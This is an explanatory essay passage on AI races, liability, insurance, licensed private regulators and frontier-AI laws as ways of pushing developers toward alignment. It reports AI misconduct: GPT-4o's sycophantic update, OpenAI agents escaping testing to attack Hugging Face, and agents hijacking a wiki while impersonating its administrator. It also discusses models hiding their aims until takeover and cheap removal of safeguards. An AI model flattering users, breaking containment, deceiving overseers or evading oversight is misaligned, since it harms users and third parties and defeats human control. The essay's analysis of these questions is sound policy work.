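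Economists call the original game a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that AI development works this way. It argues that racing is not in a competitor's own interest, because it increases several serious risks, may bring less benefit than expected and makes rivals more likely to race too. If the owners of a careless company expected to lose everything in a disaster, the 14 and the 7 in the table would be too high, and companies might do better by being careful, even without a penalty, but their rivals would have to expect the same loss.

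People playing such games sometimes act on emotion as well as calculation. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which pairs of volunteers repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the race would last. Their unsafe choices depended on how the race began, what their opponent did and their fear of falling behind, and their general willingness to take risks didn't fully explain these choices. The experiment can't show how company boards behave, but it suggests that cautious people might cut corners once a rival gets ahead.

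### A race with one winner

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) is the best-known mathematical analysis of this problem. They assume that the first powerful AI will transform the world, so being first matters enormously.

In their model, *n* teams compete. Each has a random capability *c* between 0 and *µ*, with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* builds its AI first. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works properly. Capability mostly decides who wins when *µ* is large, but when *µ* is small, a team can gain a lot by taking fewer precautions.

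A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its "enmity" towards the others. With an enmity of 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and with an enmity of 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A company that doesn't hate its rivals might still behave much as if its enmity were high if it expects to go bankrupt by coming second.

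Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If one team reduces its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing to an equally safe rival is worth *s* × *e*, so the team gains *εse*/*µ* on average. But if it wins, which has probability 1/*n*, it faces an extra risk *ε* of disaster, so it also loses *ε*/*n* on average. Teams keep reducing their safety until the gain equals the loss, at *s* = *µ*/(*en*). If *µ*/(*en*) is 1 or more, they take every precaution.

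The authors also derive formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *µ* set at 1, the three formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

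Lower enmity always reduces the risk. More teams usually increase it, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. With *µ* at 6 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from about 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent. In that case only weak teams take chances, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more competitors.

A more surprising result is that teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, because no team can tell that it is behind. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to take more risks. If all capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, but when its lead is small it has to give up most of its precautions to stay ahead.

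*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the same model to calculate each team's average payoff. For two teams with an enmity of 1 that know nothing about their capabilities, the payoff is a quarter. It would be a half if both took every precaution. As in the two-company example, everyone would prefer a careful race, but being careful alone would put a team at a disadvantage. A windfall clause, which is a promise to share extraordinary profits, could help by making second place less disastrous and so reducing enmity.

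The model has no customers who could punish a careless team before the race ends, and it assumes that precautions only slow a team down. So it isn't evidence that markets can't reward alignment. It is more useful for understanding races in which the prize for being first is so large that ordinary customers stop mattering.

In the model, the teams also know exactly how much risk they are taking. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that even people trying to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe. The most confident team would then tend to move first, and it might be confident because it had underestimated the risk.

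### How much of the hurry comes from competition

Gan tries to estimate how much competition speeds up today's leading AI laboratories. The paper describes a period that starts when AI can automate the engineering work of building AI and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. During this period, safety research steadily reduces the danger from each later generation of models. A year of safety research at the ordinary rate cuts the danger to a little over a third of what it would have been, so going slowly helps mainly by giving safety research more time.

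With three laboratories racing, the whole period takes 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent. If a common rule set the best pace for the laboratories as a group, the period would take 69 months and the chance would be about 4 per cent. If the laboratories kept racing but each had to spend a quarter of its compute on safety instead of a twentieth, the chance would fall only to about 54 per cent. If one laboratory slowed down alone, its rivals would slow down less than it did, so the industry would get only part of the benefit.

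The 75 per cent and the 18 months come from an imagined scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so these figures are not forecasts. Gan attributes most of the excess risk to the contest for commercial leadership, but this also depends on the model's assumptions. The model assumes that racing laboratories devote half their compute to developing more capable models. Impatience and indifference to other laboratories' losses can't explain such a high share, so Gan adjusts the strength of the contest until the model produces that share. When Gan assumes a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe instead of 75, competition explains less of the difference.

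Armstrong and colleagues found that information about rivals' progress makes a race more dangerous, but in Gan's model openness makes it safer. If every laboratory immediately published whatever it discovered about building more capable AI, none could get ahead, so none would gain by hurrying. The two results are compatible because learning that a rival is ahead is different from receiving everything the rival knows. Gan admits that real companies publish late, keep some research private and can't stop foreign competitors from reading what they publish. The model also leaves out people who might misuse published discoveries.

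### What happened with GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, then withdrew it a few days later. This episode is one of the best practical tests of market pressure. OpenAI's written rules for its models discourage flattery, so the update was misaligned.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. "Sycophancy" here means telling users what they want to hear, including by encouraging their anger, doubts or impulsive plans. OpenAI had made several changes to the model that each looked beneficial. One rewarded it for answers that users had given a thumbs-up. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy under control.

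Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model seemed slightly off. But it did well on the standard tests, none of which measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. OpenAI decided to trust the users. According to a New York Times investigation, republished by Khaleej Times as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, four employees said that users preferred this version's answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

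OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had judged the behaviour unacceptable and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version. It later added tests for sycophancy and said it would treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release.

This episode supports both sides. OpenAI corrected the problem within days, without waiting for a regulator, and user feedback helped alert it. But customers' preferences had also helped cause the problem, and OpenAI had ignored its own experts because of them. Users could easily notice this flaw because it appeared in almost every conversation, but they would have been much less help with a model that behaved perfectly until it had a chance to do serious harm.

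Some users also wanted the flattering personality back. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that users protested when OpenAI tried to retire GPT-4o in August 2025, and that within days OpenAI agreed to keep it for paying customers. By early 2026 only 0.1 per cent of users, perhaps 100,000 people, still chose it each day, and OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in February. Some of its remaining users tried to train their own copies.

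By then people had to pay for GPT-4o and newer models were more capable, so the 0.1 per cent figure doesn't show that everyone else disliked it. The Decoder, summarising the New York Times investigation, reports that returning users remained one of OpenAI's main measures of success, and that the company had recently made ChatGPT warmer again. The same investigation linked ChatGPT to 50 mental health crises, including three deaths. The people harmed were customers themselves, so even harm to a product's users may not put enough pressure on the company selling it.

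### Cheap Chinese models in American companies

The GPT-4o episode involved one company and its own users, but there is also evidence about which models businesses choose. A report by the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and of the House select committee on China found that American companies, from startups to some of the largest, increasingly use Chinese open-weight models because these are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best American ones.

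IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) describes the three companies in the report. Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models in an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. The food delivery company DoorDash had made substantial use of 25 families of Chinese models. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its programming tool Cursor, on a model from Moonshot.

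These companies chose Chinese models even though some of those models have a poor safety record. GLM-5.2, for example, refused none of SaferAI's dangerous tasks. CNAS (2026), an American research organisation, reports that agents based on DeepSeek's models were 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions. Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert quoted in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), expects companies to keep ignoring security and safety whenever doing so lowers their initial costs.

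That may be a little unfair to the companies. Airbnb runs its Chinese models on servers in the United States, which makes customers' data much less likely to reach China. A company that answers questions about holiday bookings may also have little to fear from a model's willingness to help hackers. If someone uses the same model to attack a bank, the bank suffers and Airbnb doesn't. As an example of such an attack, the chairmen cite the break-ins at several of South Korea's largest banks in September and October 2026, reportedly carried out with a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

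Free models also weaken customers' influence over developers. Airbnb and DoorDash told investigators that they had never paid a Chinese developer, so they could not punish one by stopping their payments. Developers still want people to use their models, and the chairmen note that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, which could eventually give those users more influence. But a customer who has already downloaded a model can keep using it without contacting the developer.

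Cursor's customers did not know that Composer 2 used a Chinese model until an independent developer worked it out. Customers can hardly reward a well-aligned model if they don't know which model they are using. The chairmen propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product, which would help customers learn which models they are using but not how well aligned those models are.

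The report is weaker evidence about alignment than about price. The chairmen chose three companies to illustrate a danger they were already worried about, and they were mostly interested in Chinese influence and national security. Businesses also had no equally cheap and capable American model to choose. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the top American open-weight model came tenth in an independent ranking, behind six Chinese ones. Many companies might prefer a safer model that cost the same and worked as well. But market pressure would have to work even when the safer model cost more, since that is when a builder is tempted to skip alignment.

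### When the market does pay for alignment

Nielsen worries instead that markets reward alignment too well. He calls most alignment work "market-supplied safety", meaning safety that companies pay for because it helps them sell products. In his view, RLHF made ChatGPT polite and so successful that it helped to start an intense, very well-funded race towards superintelligence. He expects this to happen repeatedly, as each improvement in alignment makes more powerful systems acceptable to customers and governments.

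Nobody can make much money from preventing the spread of dangerous technologies, so the market provides too little of it. Militaries, criminals and others can also adapt the methods companies use to align their products for their own purposes. Nielsen therefore thinks people who want to reduce the danger should usually work on something the market won't fund, such as governance, new institutions or slowing AI development.

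In June 2025 he added a postscript answering his critics, some of whom had accused him of wanting people to build uncontrolled superintelligence. He replied that they were confusing control over AI with safety from it. He compared alignment to arm strength in a swimmer who hopes to reach the Olympics. Stronger arms probably help, but a swimmer who thought about nothing else would build muscle and still swim slowly.

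Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, raised the harder objection that if a single superintelligent system is going to end up in charge of everything, its alignment matters more than anything else. Nielsen answers that alignment would still be only one part of making the world safe, and that companies will always spend plenty on it. He suspects that alignment work has brought superintelligence closer but made it less likely that one system will dominate, though he admits that the issue is very complicated.

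Nielsen says he wishes he knew what people should do instead. He suggests asking whether a piece of work makes AI companies more powerful or strengthens institutions and defences elsewhere. He also believes that many people working on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic have made extinction, or something similarly bad, more likely, though he desperately hopes he is wrong.

Nielsen's argument is most convincing for alignment that customers can see. Companies have good reason to make a chatbot polite or stop an agent from deleting files, and they probably don't need outside researchers to encourage them. The argument is less convincing for research into deception or hidden aims. If Christiano is right that people will be content with systems that merely appear aligned, companies may spend very little on checking whether they actually are. The market would then be neglecting this research, and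 Nielsen's own reasoning would favour doing more of it.

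## Liability, insurance and licensed private regulators

Market pressure is weakest when an AI system harms people who are not its developer's customers. A government can add to that pressure without telling companies how to build their systems. It can make them pay for the harm they cause, require them to insure against it, or require them to hire a licensed private regulator. All three make carelessness expensive and let each company find the cheapest way to be careful. A direct command, such as a ban or a compulsory test, leaves companies less choice and works only if officials know what to command.

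In the earlier example of two competing companies, any penalty above 4 units made caution the better choice for each company, whatever its rival did. A penalty for causing a takeover is harder to arrange, because nobody knows how likely a takeover is and nobody could collect the penalty after one.

### Why a company may refuse a worthwhile precaution

In the United States, tort law is the set of rules for suing people who cause harm. The victim usually has to prove negligence, meaning that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm.

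A company that expects to pay for all the harm it causes has a good reason to prevent it, but no company can pay more than it has. Suppose an AI disaster would do $10 trillion of harm, and a $1 billion precaution would cut its probability from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. On average, the precaution would prevent 0.005 × $10 trillion, or $50 billion, of harm, which is fifty times its cost. But a company with only $100 billion to lose would save itself just 0.005 × $100 billion, or $0.5 billion, so it would not spend $1 billion on the precaution.

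Doubling the damages a court could award would make no difference, because the company would go bankrupt either way. The precaution would pay for itself only if the company had more than $200 billion to lose. After a takeover there might be no working courts, in which case the company's expected legal bill would be zero.

### Charging for the risk in advance

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from possible catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. He therefore wants courts to impose punitive damages, which are payments on top of the victim's losses, before such a catastrophe happens. If an AI system caused an accident small enough for a court to handle, its developer would also have to pay for having risked something much worse.

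Suppose the $1 billion precaution would also cut the chance of a smaller, related accident from 20 per cent to 10 per cent. The precaution had cost $0.5 billion more than it was worth to the company. Punitive damages of $5 billion for the smaller accident would make up the difference, since reducing the chance of paying them by 10 percentage points is worth $0.5 billion. But to give the company an incentive equal to the full $50 billion benefit, the damages would have to be about $495 billion, nearly five times what it has. So Weil's remedy could justify precautions that cost very little relative to their benefit, but it could not make this company take the full risk into account.

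Weil's talk *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* combines punitive damages with compulsory insurance and strict liability, under which a victim doesn't have to prove carelessness. Americans who blast with dynamite or keep a pet tiger already have to pay for the injuries that result, even if they took reasonable precautions. Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that developing the most advanced AI is similar.

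Under a negligence rule, a victim might have to show that a better training method existed and that a careful developer would have used it. Researchers often don't know how to prevent a given kind of misalignment, so a developer could follow standard practice and still cause a disaster. Strict liability would give developers a reason to look for better methods, because they would be liable even if they had been careful.

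### Objections to Weil's remedy

Even under strict liability, a victim has to prove that a particular system caused the harm. That may be easy if the developer kept records of what its agents did, but it is much harder if criminals used several models and deleted the evidence. Weil's proposal for punitive damages would also require a court to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that didn't happen. If one expert put it at 1 per cent and another at 0.001 per cent, their recommended damages could differ by a factor of a thousand.

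Courts are reluctant to award such sums. In 2003 the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the victim's compensation would be constitutional. If the smaller accident did $100 million of damage, nine times that would be $900 million, well below the $5 billion needed in the example. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's summary of his proposal, lists the limits on punitive damages and the need to prove negligence as two main faults in current law. He accepts that his solutions are much more controversial than his description of the problem, but says most critics doubt either that AI could cause a catastrophe or that politicians would adopt his ideas.

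A more troubling objection, raised in the comments on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, is that companies might prevent the small accidents that serve as warnings without doing much to prevent a catastrophe. For example, a developer could stop its agents from deleting databases by making them ask permission first, but this would do nothing about a model that was hiding its aims. Weil agrees that this is a danger, and wants damages to depend heavily on how closely the small harm is related to the large one, so that a developer would save the most by preventing accidents whose causes could also lead to disaster.

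That is a sensible rule, but courts would have to know which accidents those are. The rule also works only if accidents happen before a takeover. A system capable of taking over might avoid causing any trouble until it could succeed, so its developer would owe no damages before then.

Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think tort law should mostly be a "gap-filler" until governments introduce proper regulation. Weil (2024) replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability directly addresses what he sees as the main problem, that developers impose risks on other people. He may well be right about ordinary accidents, but the gap-filler view seems more convincing for a takeover, because how much liability makes developers pay for that risk depends on smaller accidents that may never happen.

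### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The damage was small compared with what similar agents might one day do, so the case is a good test of whether courts will penalise a developer for losing control of its systems even when no catastrophe results.

In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about how safely it tested them. He says that OpenAI puts safeguards on the models it releases but deliberately omits or removes them when experimenting. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment they could break out of. According to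 Bonta, OpenAI has admitted to his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

The suit rests on California's laws against unfair competition, which includes misleading the public, and public nuisance, which covers conduct that endangers or obstructs the community at large. The state is therefore suing over the danger to everyone, and does not have to show that Hugging Face lost a great deal of money. The case resembles Weil's proposal in this respect.

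The remedies are less similar. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. Taking away those profits would remove the reward for carelessness, but would not charge OpenAI for the danger to other people. An order to change its practices would be a direct command from a judge to one company.

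Bonta also wants civil penalties, but these may bear little relation to the risk, since a penalty set per violation doesn't depend on how close anyone came to a catastrophe. Florida sued OpenAI in June over harm from ChatGPT, and PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that Florida is seeking up to $10,000 per violation. At that rate, a court could impose at most $800,000 if it treated 80 losses of control as 80 violations, but up to $10 billion if it instead counted a million misled users.

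OpenAI's spokesman told Boone that the suit seemed to single out the company over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified, and that OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. The reply may be fair, but it shows why common practice is a poor standard. If all the laboratories are taking the same risk, a court that compared OpenAI only with its rivals would find nothing wrong. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR and similar organisations have told Congress that many leading companies mainly use other AI systems to watch the models they test, or restrain the models with written instructions.

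Nobody disputes that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so the state does not have to settle the hardest question about causation. It has had more trouble finding out about other incidents. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. The claim that OpenAI misled people depends on what it had promised. A developer that promised nothing about safety would be harder to sue on that ground, so some companies might decide to promise less.

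Bonta repeated in his newsletter on 22 November that OpenAI had "put growth and speed ahead of safety", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The court has not yet ruled on his allegations. Such cases can take years, during which OpenAI will probably release several more generations of models. But the lawsuit could prompt other developers to try to avoid similar suits even before there is a verdict.

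### How insurance could reward alignment

An insurer that may have to pay for a developer's accidents has a reason to find out how likely they are. It could charge less to cover a model that had passed more rigorous tests, or refuse to cover a company that kept the insurer's inspectors out. A developer would then save money on insurance by aligning its systems, even if its customers never noticed the improvement.

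Compulsory insurance could also help when a company has too little to lose. Suppose the law required the company in the earlier example to carry $300 billion of cover. The precaution would reduce the insurer's expected payout by 0.005 × $300 billion, or $1.5 billion. If the insurer lowered the premium by that amount, the company would gain by spending $1 billion on the precaution. Weil would require more cover for models with more dangerous capabilities.

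So far, insurers have mostly tried to avoid AI risks. Older policies often covered them without mentioning AI. For example, according to the law firm Fenwick, a policy against cyberattacks might pay for a data breach involving an AI system. Some insurers now offer explicit cover for AI, but more are excluding it. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policies for the industry, introduced an exclusion for generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) in businesses' general liability policies. *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks* reports that commercial insurers have since gone from "discussing to implementing" such exclusions.

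In 2025 the insurer Berkley went further with what it calls an absolute exclusion, which applies to developing AI as well as using it. It wrote the exclusion for policies that protect company directors, professionals who make mistakes and people who manage money for others. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) suggests that customers may have the most influence over how far exclusions spread, because they can bargain at renewal or switch insurers.

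AI exclusions could indirectly put some pressure on developers. A hospital that has to pay for its own AI accidents may choose a more reliable model, or do without one. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, regards slower adoption as a problem and proposes four policies to develop the insurance market. People worried about a takeover might welcome slower adoption, but an insurer that has excluded AI also has no reason to inspect it.

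### Pricing something that has never happened

Car insurers know which drivers are dangerous because they have records of millions of accidents, but no such records exist for AI takeovers. Suppose the leading developers have together operated for 20 company-years without a disaster. If the true risk were 1 per cent per company per year, the chance of this clean record would be 0.99²⁰, or about 82 per cent. If the risk were 0.5 per cent, the chance would be about 90 per cent. The record fits both figures almost equally well, so an insurer can't use it to tell whether a precaution has halved the risk and deserves a discount.

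Insurers could look at tests and near misses instead, and the Hugging Face incident gave them a good deal to study. But they would rely on the same imperfect tests as everyone else, which a misaligned model might pass.

Insurers also depend on their customers' losses happening at different times. Houses in different cities rarely burn down on the same day, so the premiums from all the owners can cover the few who have fires. But thousands of businesses may use the same AI model, and a flaw in it could harm them all at once. In a takeover, the insurer would be among the victims and would never have to pay, so it has no financial reason to include that risk in the premium.

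Insurers are therefore most likely to reward alignment work that prevents frequent, moderately expensive accidents. Some of this work might also make a takeover less likely, for instance by stopping agents from breaking into other computers to complete a task. Insurers would have no particular reason to pay for alignment work that doesn't prevent such accidents.

### A market in regulators

Governments could require companies to buy inspection separately from insurance. Gillian Hadfield, of Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, of Anthropic, first proposed this in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). A later version, *Regulatory Markets* (2023), argues that legislators lack the technical knowledge to write detailed rules for AI. Companies have that knowledge, but voters have not chosen them to decide what risks the public should accept.

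In a system of licensed private regulators, a government would decide what result it wanted, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. It would then license several regulators, which could be companies or nonprofits, after checking that their methods achieved that result. Every developer would have to hire one of them and follow its requirements. The regulators could write rules, run tests, examine data and, with the government's permission, collect fines. The government would keep checking the results, and could suspend or revoke the licence of a regulator that did badly.

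Hadfield and Clark describe how this might work for the risk that AI helps someone make biological weapons. The government would set a date by which every developer of a leading model, open-weight or closed, had to hire a licensed testing company. A panel of experts would license only companies whose tests justified "high confidence" that a model would not help terrorists make the most dangerous toxins. The panel would decide what counted as high confidence and could raise its standard as testing improved.

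The main attraction of licensed private regulators is that people could make money by inventing better ways to check AI. Hadfield and Clark doubt that civil servants will ever do this as well as businesses can. A government would also have fewer organisations to watch, perhaps five or ten regulators instead of a thousand developers, and regulators would have a reason to report competitors who cheated.

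### Choosing the most lenient regulator

Developers would pay their regulators and could switch regulators, so a regulator could win customers by asking very little of them. Hadfield and Clark intend regulators to compete on cost and efficiency, not on how well they protect the public. Every licensed regulator is supposed to achieve the result the government has set, and one that was too lenient would lose its licence.

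Private oversight has failed before when governments didn't supervise it closely enough. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies gave risky investments good ratings. Hadfield and Clark point out that the law shielded those agencies from liability for their mistakes, and that no government formally supervised them. American aviation officials, who had too little money for proper oversight, let Boeing certify much of its own work on the 737 MAX, and two of the planes crashed.

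The danger is probably greater for takeover than for cars or aircraft. If a lenient regulator's cars crash twice as often as its competitors' cars, the government can count the crashes and withdraw its licence. But until a takeover happened, lenient and strict regulators of advanced AI would have the same record of no takeovers. The government would have to judge the quality of each regulator's tests, which takes much of the expertise it was hoping to get from the regulators. The panel in the biological weapons example would have the same problem, because it would judge confidence in advance instead of counting attacks.

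There may also be too few leading developers for a competitive market in regulation. Hadfield and Clark admit that if only two or three companies build a type of AI, those companies cannot support several competing regulators. A regulator with one large customer would risk losing much of its income if it offended that customer.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) draws heavily on Hadfield and Clark. It proposes private bodies that would develop standards, tests and audits for the leading companies, with AI agents allowing a small staff to do much more of this work. SB 813, a bill introduced in California in 2025, proposed a similar system in which private bodies approved by the state would certify AI models, and developers of certified models would have a defence against some lawsuits. The defence would encourage developers to take part, but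 it would make a lenient regulator more harmful, because a developer with an undeserved certificate would escape both proper inspection and part of its liability.

### Developers who are hard to find or sue

Liability, insurance and licensing all work best on companies that are easy to find and have a lot to lose. The leading AI companies fit that description and will probably be the first to build a system capable of taking over, whereas the weakest-link argument is about other developers.

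Nobody can sue, insure or license a developer without knowing who it is. If someone published a powerful model under a false name, the government could only act against those it could find, such as the cloud companies that ran the model or the businesses that used it. It could make those businesses liable for using a model that no licensed regulator had examined. This would discourage respectable companies, but not a criminal who owned enough chips to run the model. Hadfield and Clark concede that governments will struggle to regulate bad actors as powerful open-weight models spread.

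A country can more easily enforce its rules against foreign developers that want to do business there. Its courts can seize what they own in the country, and its government can close the market to companies without an approved regulator. Hadfield and Clark think that the same private regulator could hold licences from several governments, so a company could enter many countries without facing an entirely new inspection in each. Countries would not have to agree on common rules. But Airbnb and DoorDash paid nothing for their Chinese models, so the models' developers would not have lost any revenue from them if sales had been cut off. Imposing liability or insurance requirements on Airbnb and DoorDash would be easier, but the requirements would cover only harm connected with their own use of the models.

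Someone who modifies a published model at home may have very little to lose. If their savings are $100,000, a precaution that halves a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe saves them an expected 0.005 × $100,000, or $500. They would refuse it even at a price of $1,000, and compulsory insurance would help only if they bought it.

A government could instead hold the original publisher responsible for modifications it should have foreseen. Vonk estimates that removing GLM-5.3's safeguards costs about $1,200, so its publisher would find it difficult to argue that it could not have foreseen someone doing so. Such liability could persuade publishers to remove dangerous material from their training data or keep their most capable models private. It might also discourage them from publishing useful models that are unlikely to hurt anyone.

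Victims can still face many obstacles to recovering their losses. For example, the attackers who broke into South Korean banks reportedly relied on a DeepSeek model. To recover its losses, a bank would have to identify the attackers or convince a court that DeepSeek was responsible for what strangers did with a model it had given away. If the court held DeepSeek responsible, the bank would then have to collect the money from a company in China.

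## Laws that bind developers, and what an inspector can check

Besides making carelessness expensive, a government can give developers direct orders. It can do so before anyone is hurt, and without a victim who can prove who caused the harm. But officials must be able to tell whether a developer has obeyed, and this is very difficult with alignment.

### Three kinds of command

A legislature could require alignment by making it illegal to run a system that doesn't keep to its developer's goals and limits, much as car safety rules require a car to stop within a certain distance. Such a law would directly address the premise that some builders won't align their systems, but inspectors would need a test of alignment about as reliable as a test of brakes.

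A duty to follow a procedure is easier to enforce. The law might require a developer to publish a safety plan, run certain tests, report accidents or admit auditors, and an official can check whether a report arrived on time. However, a developer could complete every step and still release a misaligned model if the tests were poor or nobody acted on the results.

A government could also take the power to forbid a company from training or releasing a particular model, as medicines regulators can refuse to approve a drug. This could work even if nobody knew how to align the model, because a model that nobody trains can't take over. Officials would still have to decide which models to forbid, and perhaps defend their decisions in court.

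### What the existing laws require

Four laws now cover the developers of the most capable models, one in the European Union and three in American states.

| Law | Who has the main safety duties | Main duties | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, or that the European Commission designates | Test the model, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
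| California's SB 53 | Developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of leading models, with annual revenue above $500 million | Register with the state, publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |
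| Illinois's SB 315 | Large developers of leading models | Duties similar to New York's, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | January 2027 |

In *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) describes the Illinois law as the first in any state to require yearly independent audits of these developers.

All four laws mainly impose procedures, and none requires a model to be aligned. The EU law comes closest, because it requires developers to reduce "systemic risks" and its preamble includes problems of control and alignment among these risks. It is also the only one that lets officials take a model off the market. New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act in 2025 that would have banned large developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this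 ban and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

Thresholds based on training compute can exclude capable models. Epoch AI estimates that the original GPT-4 is above the EU's threshold and that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, a considerably more capable model, is below it. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, but it has to notice the model first. The American revenue thresholds spare small companies the cost of compliance, but they also exempt any small group that builds something dangerous, and the weakest-link argument is mainly about developers of that kind.

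The laws have had little time to work. New York's and Illinois's had not taken effect by early December 2026, and the Commission had been able to fine model developers for only four months. California's suit against OpenAI relies on much older kinds of law. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a programming model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the company's own framework required for a model so good at hacking. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, and that the safeguards were meant for models that could also work alone for long periods. A court can settle this dispute over what OpenAI had promised without knowing whether the model was aligned.

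A law that makes developers keep the promises in their own safety frameworks has less effect when they can rewrite those frameworks to promise less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a complaint from the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that the third version of Anthropic's safety policy dropped the company's commitment to slow down or stop, whatever its rivals did, if it could not show that the risk was under control. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility, and he may be right.

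Reporting duties depend a lot on how the law defines an incident. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to work on their tasks together. Some posed as its administrator by creating an account whose name had a Cyrillic letter in place of the identical-looking Latin one. OpenAI seems to have known about this for many months before the public did. SB 53's definition of a critical incident covers a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The wiki takeover probably meets neither test, but a report of it would have been a useful warning of the attack on Hugging Face.

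### Recalling a model people have already downloaded

If the European Commission finds that a model poses a serious risk, it can require the developer to restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. This power is strong when the model is closed. OpenAI replaced its flattering version of GPT-4o within days, and it could do the same if an official ordered it to.

Suppose instead that the Commission orders the recall of an open-weight model six months after its release. The developer can delete its own copy of the weights, and platforms such as Hugging Face can take down theirs. Large companies in Europe would probably stop using the model to avoid trouble with regulators. But the developer doesn't know everyone who downloaded the model and can't disable their copies. If the owners of 99.9 per cent of a million copies deleted them, a thousand would remain, and anyone could make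 more from those. Most of the remaining copies might also be outside Europe, where the order has no force.

The Commission would also find it hard to regulate the people who modify the model. Under its guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally takes on a developer's duties only if they use more than about a third of the compute used to train the original, and removing a model's safeguards takes far less.

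A recall could still reduce the number of careless users, which matters if the main danger is an accident with a modified copy, but it can't reliably stop a determined user. For open-weight models, the power to forbid a model is therefore much more useful before release. The EU law gives officials some chance to act before release, because a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the compute threshold.

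### How large a fine has to be

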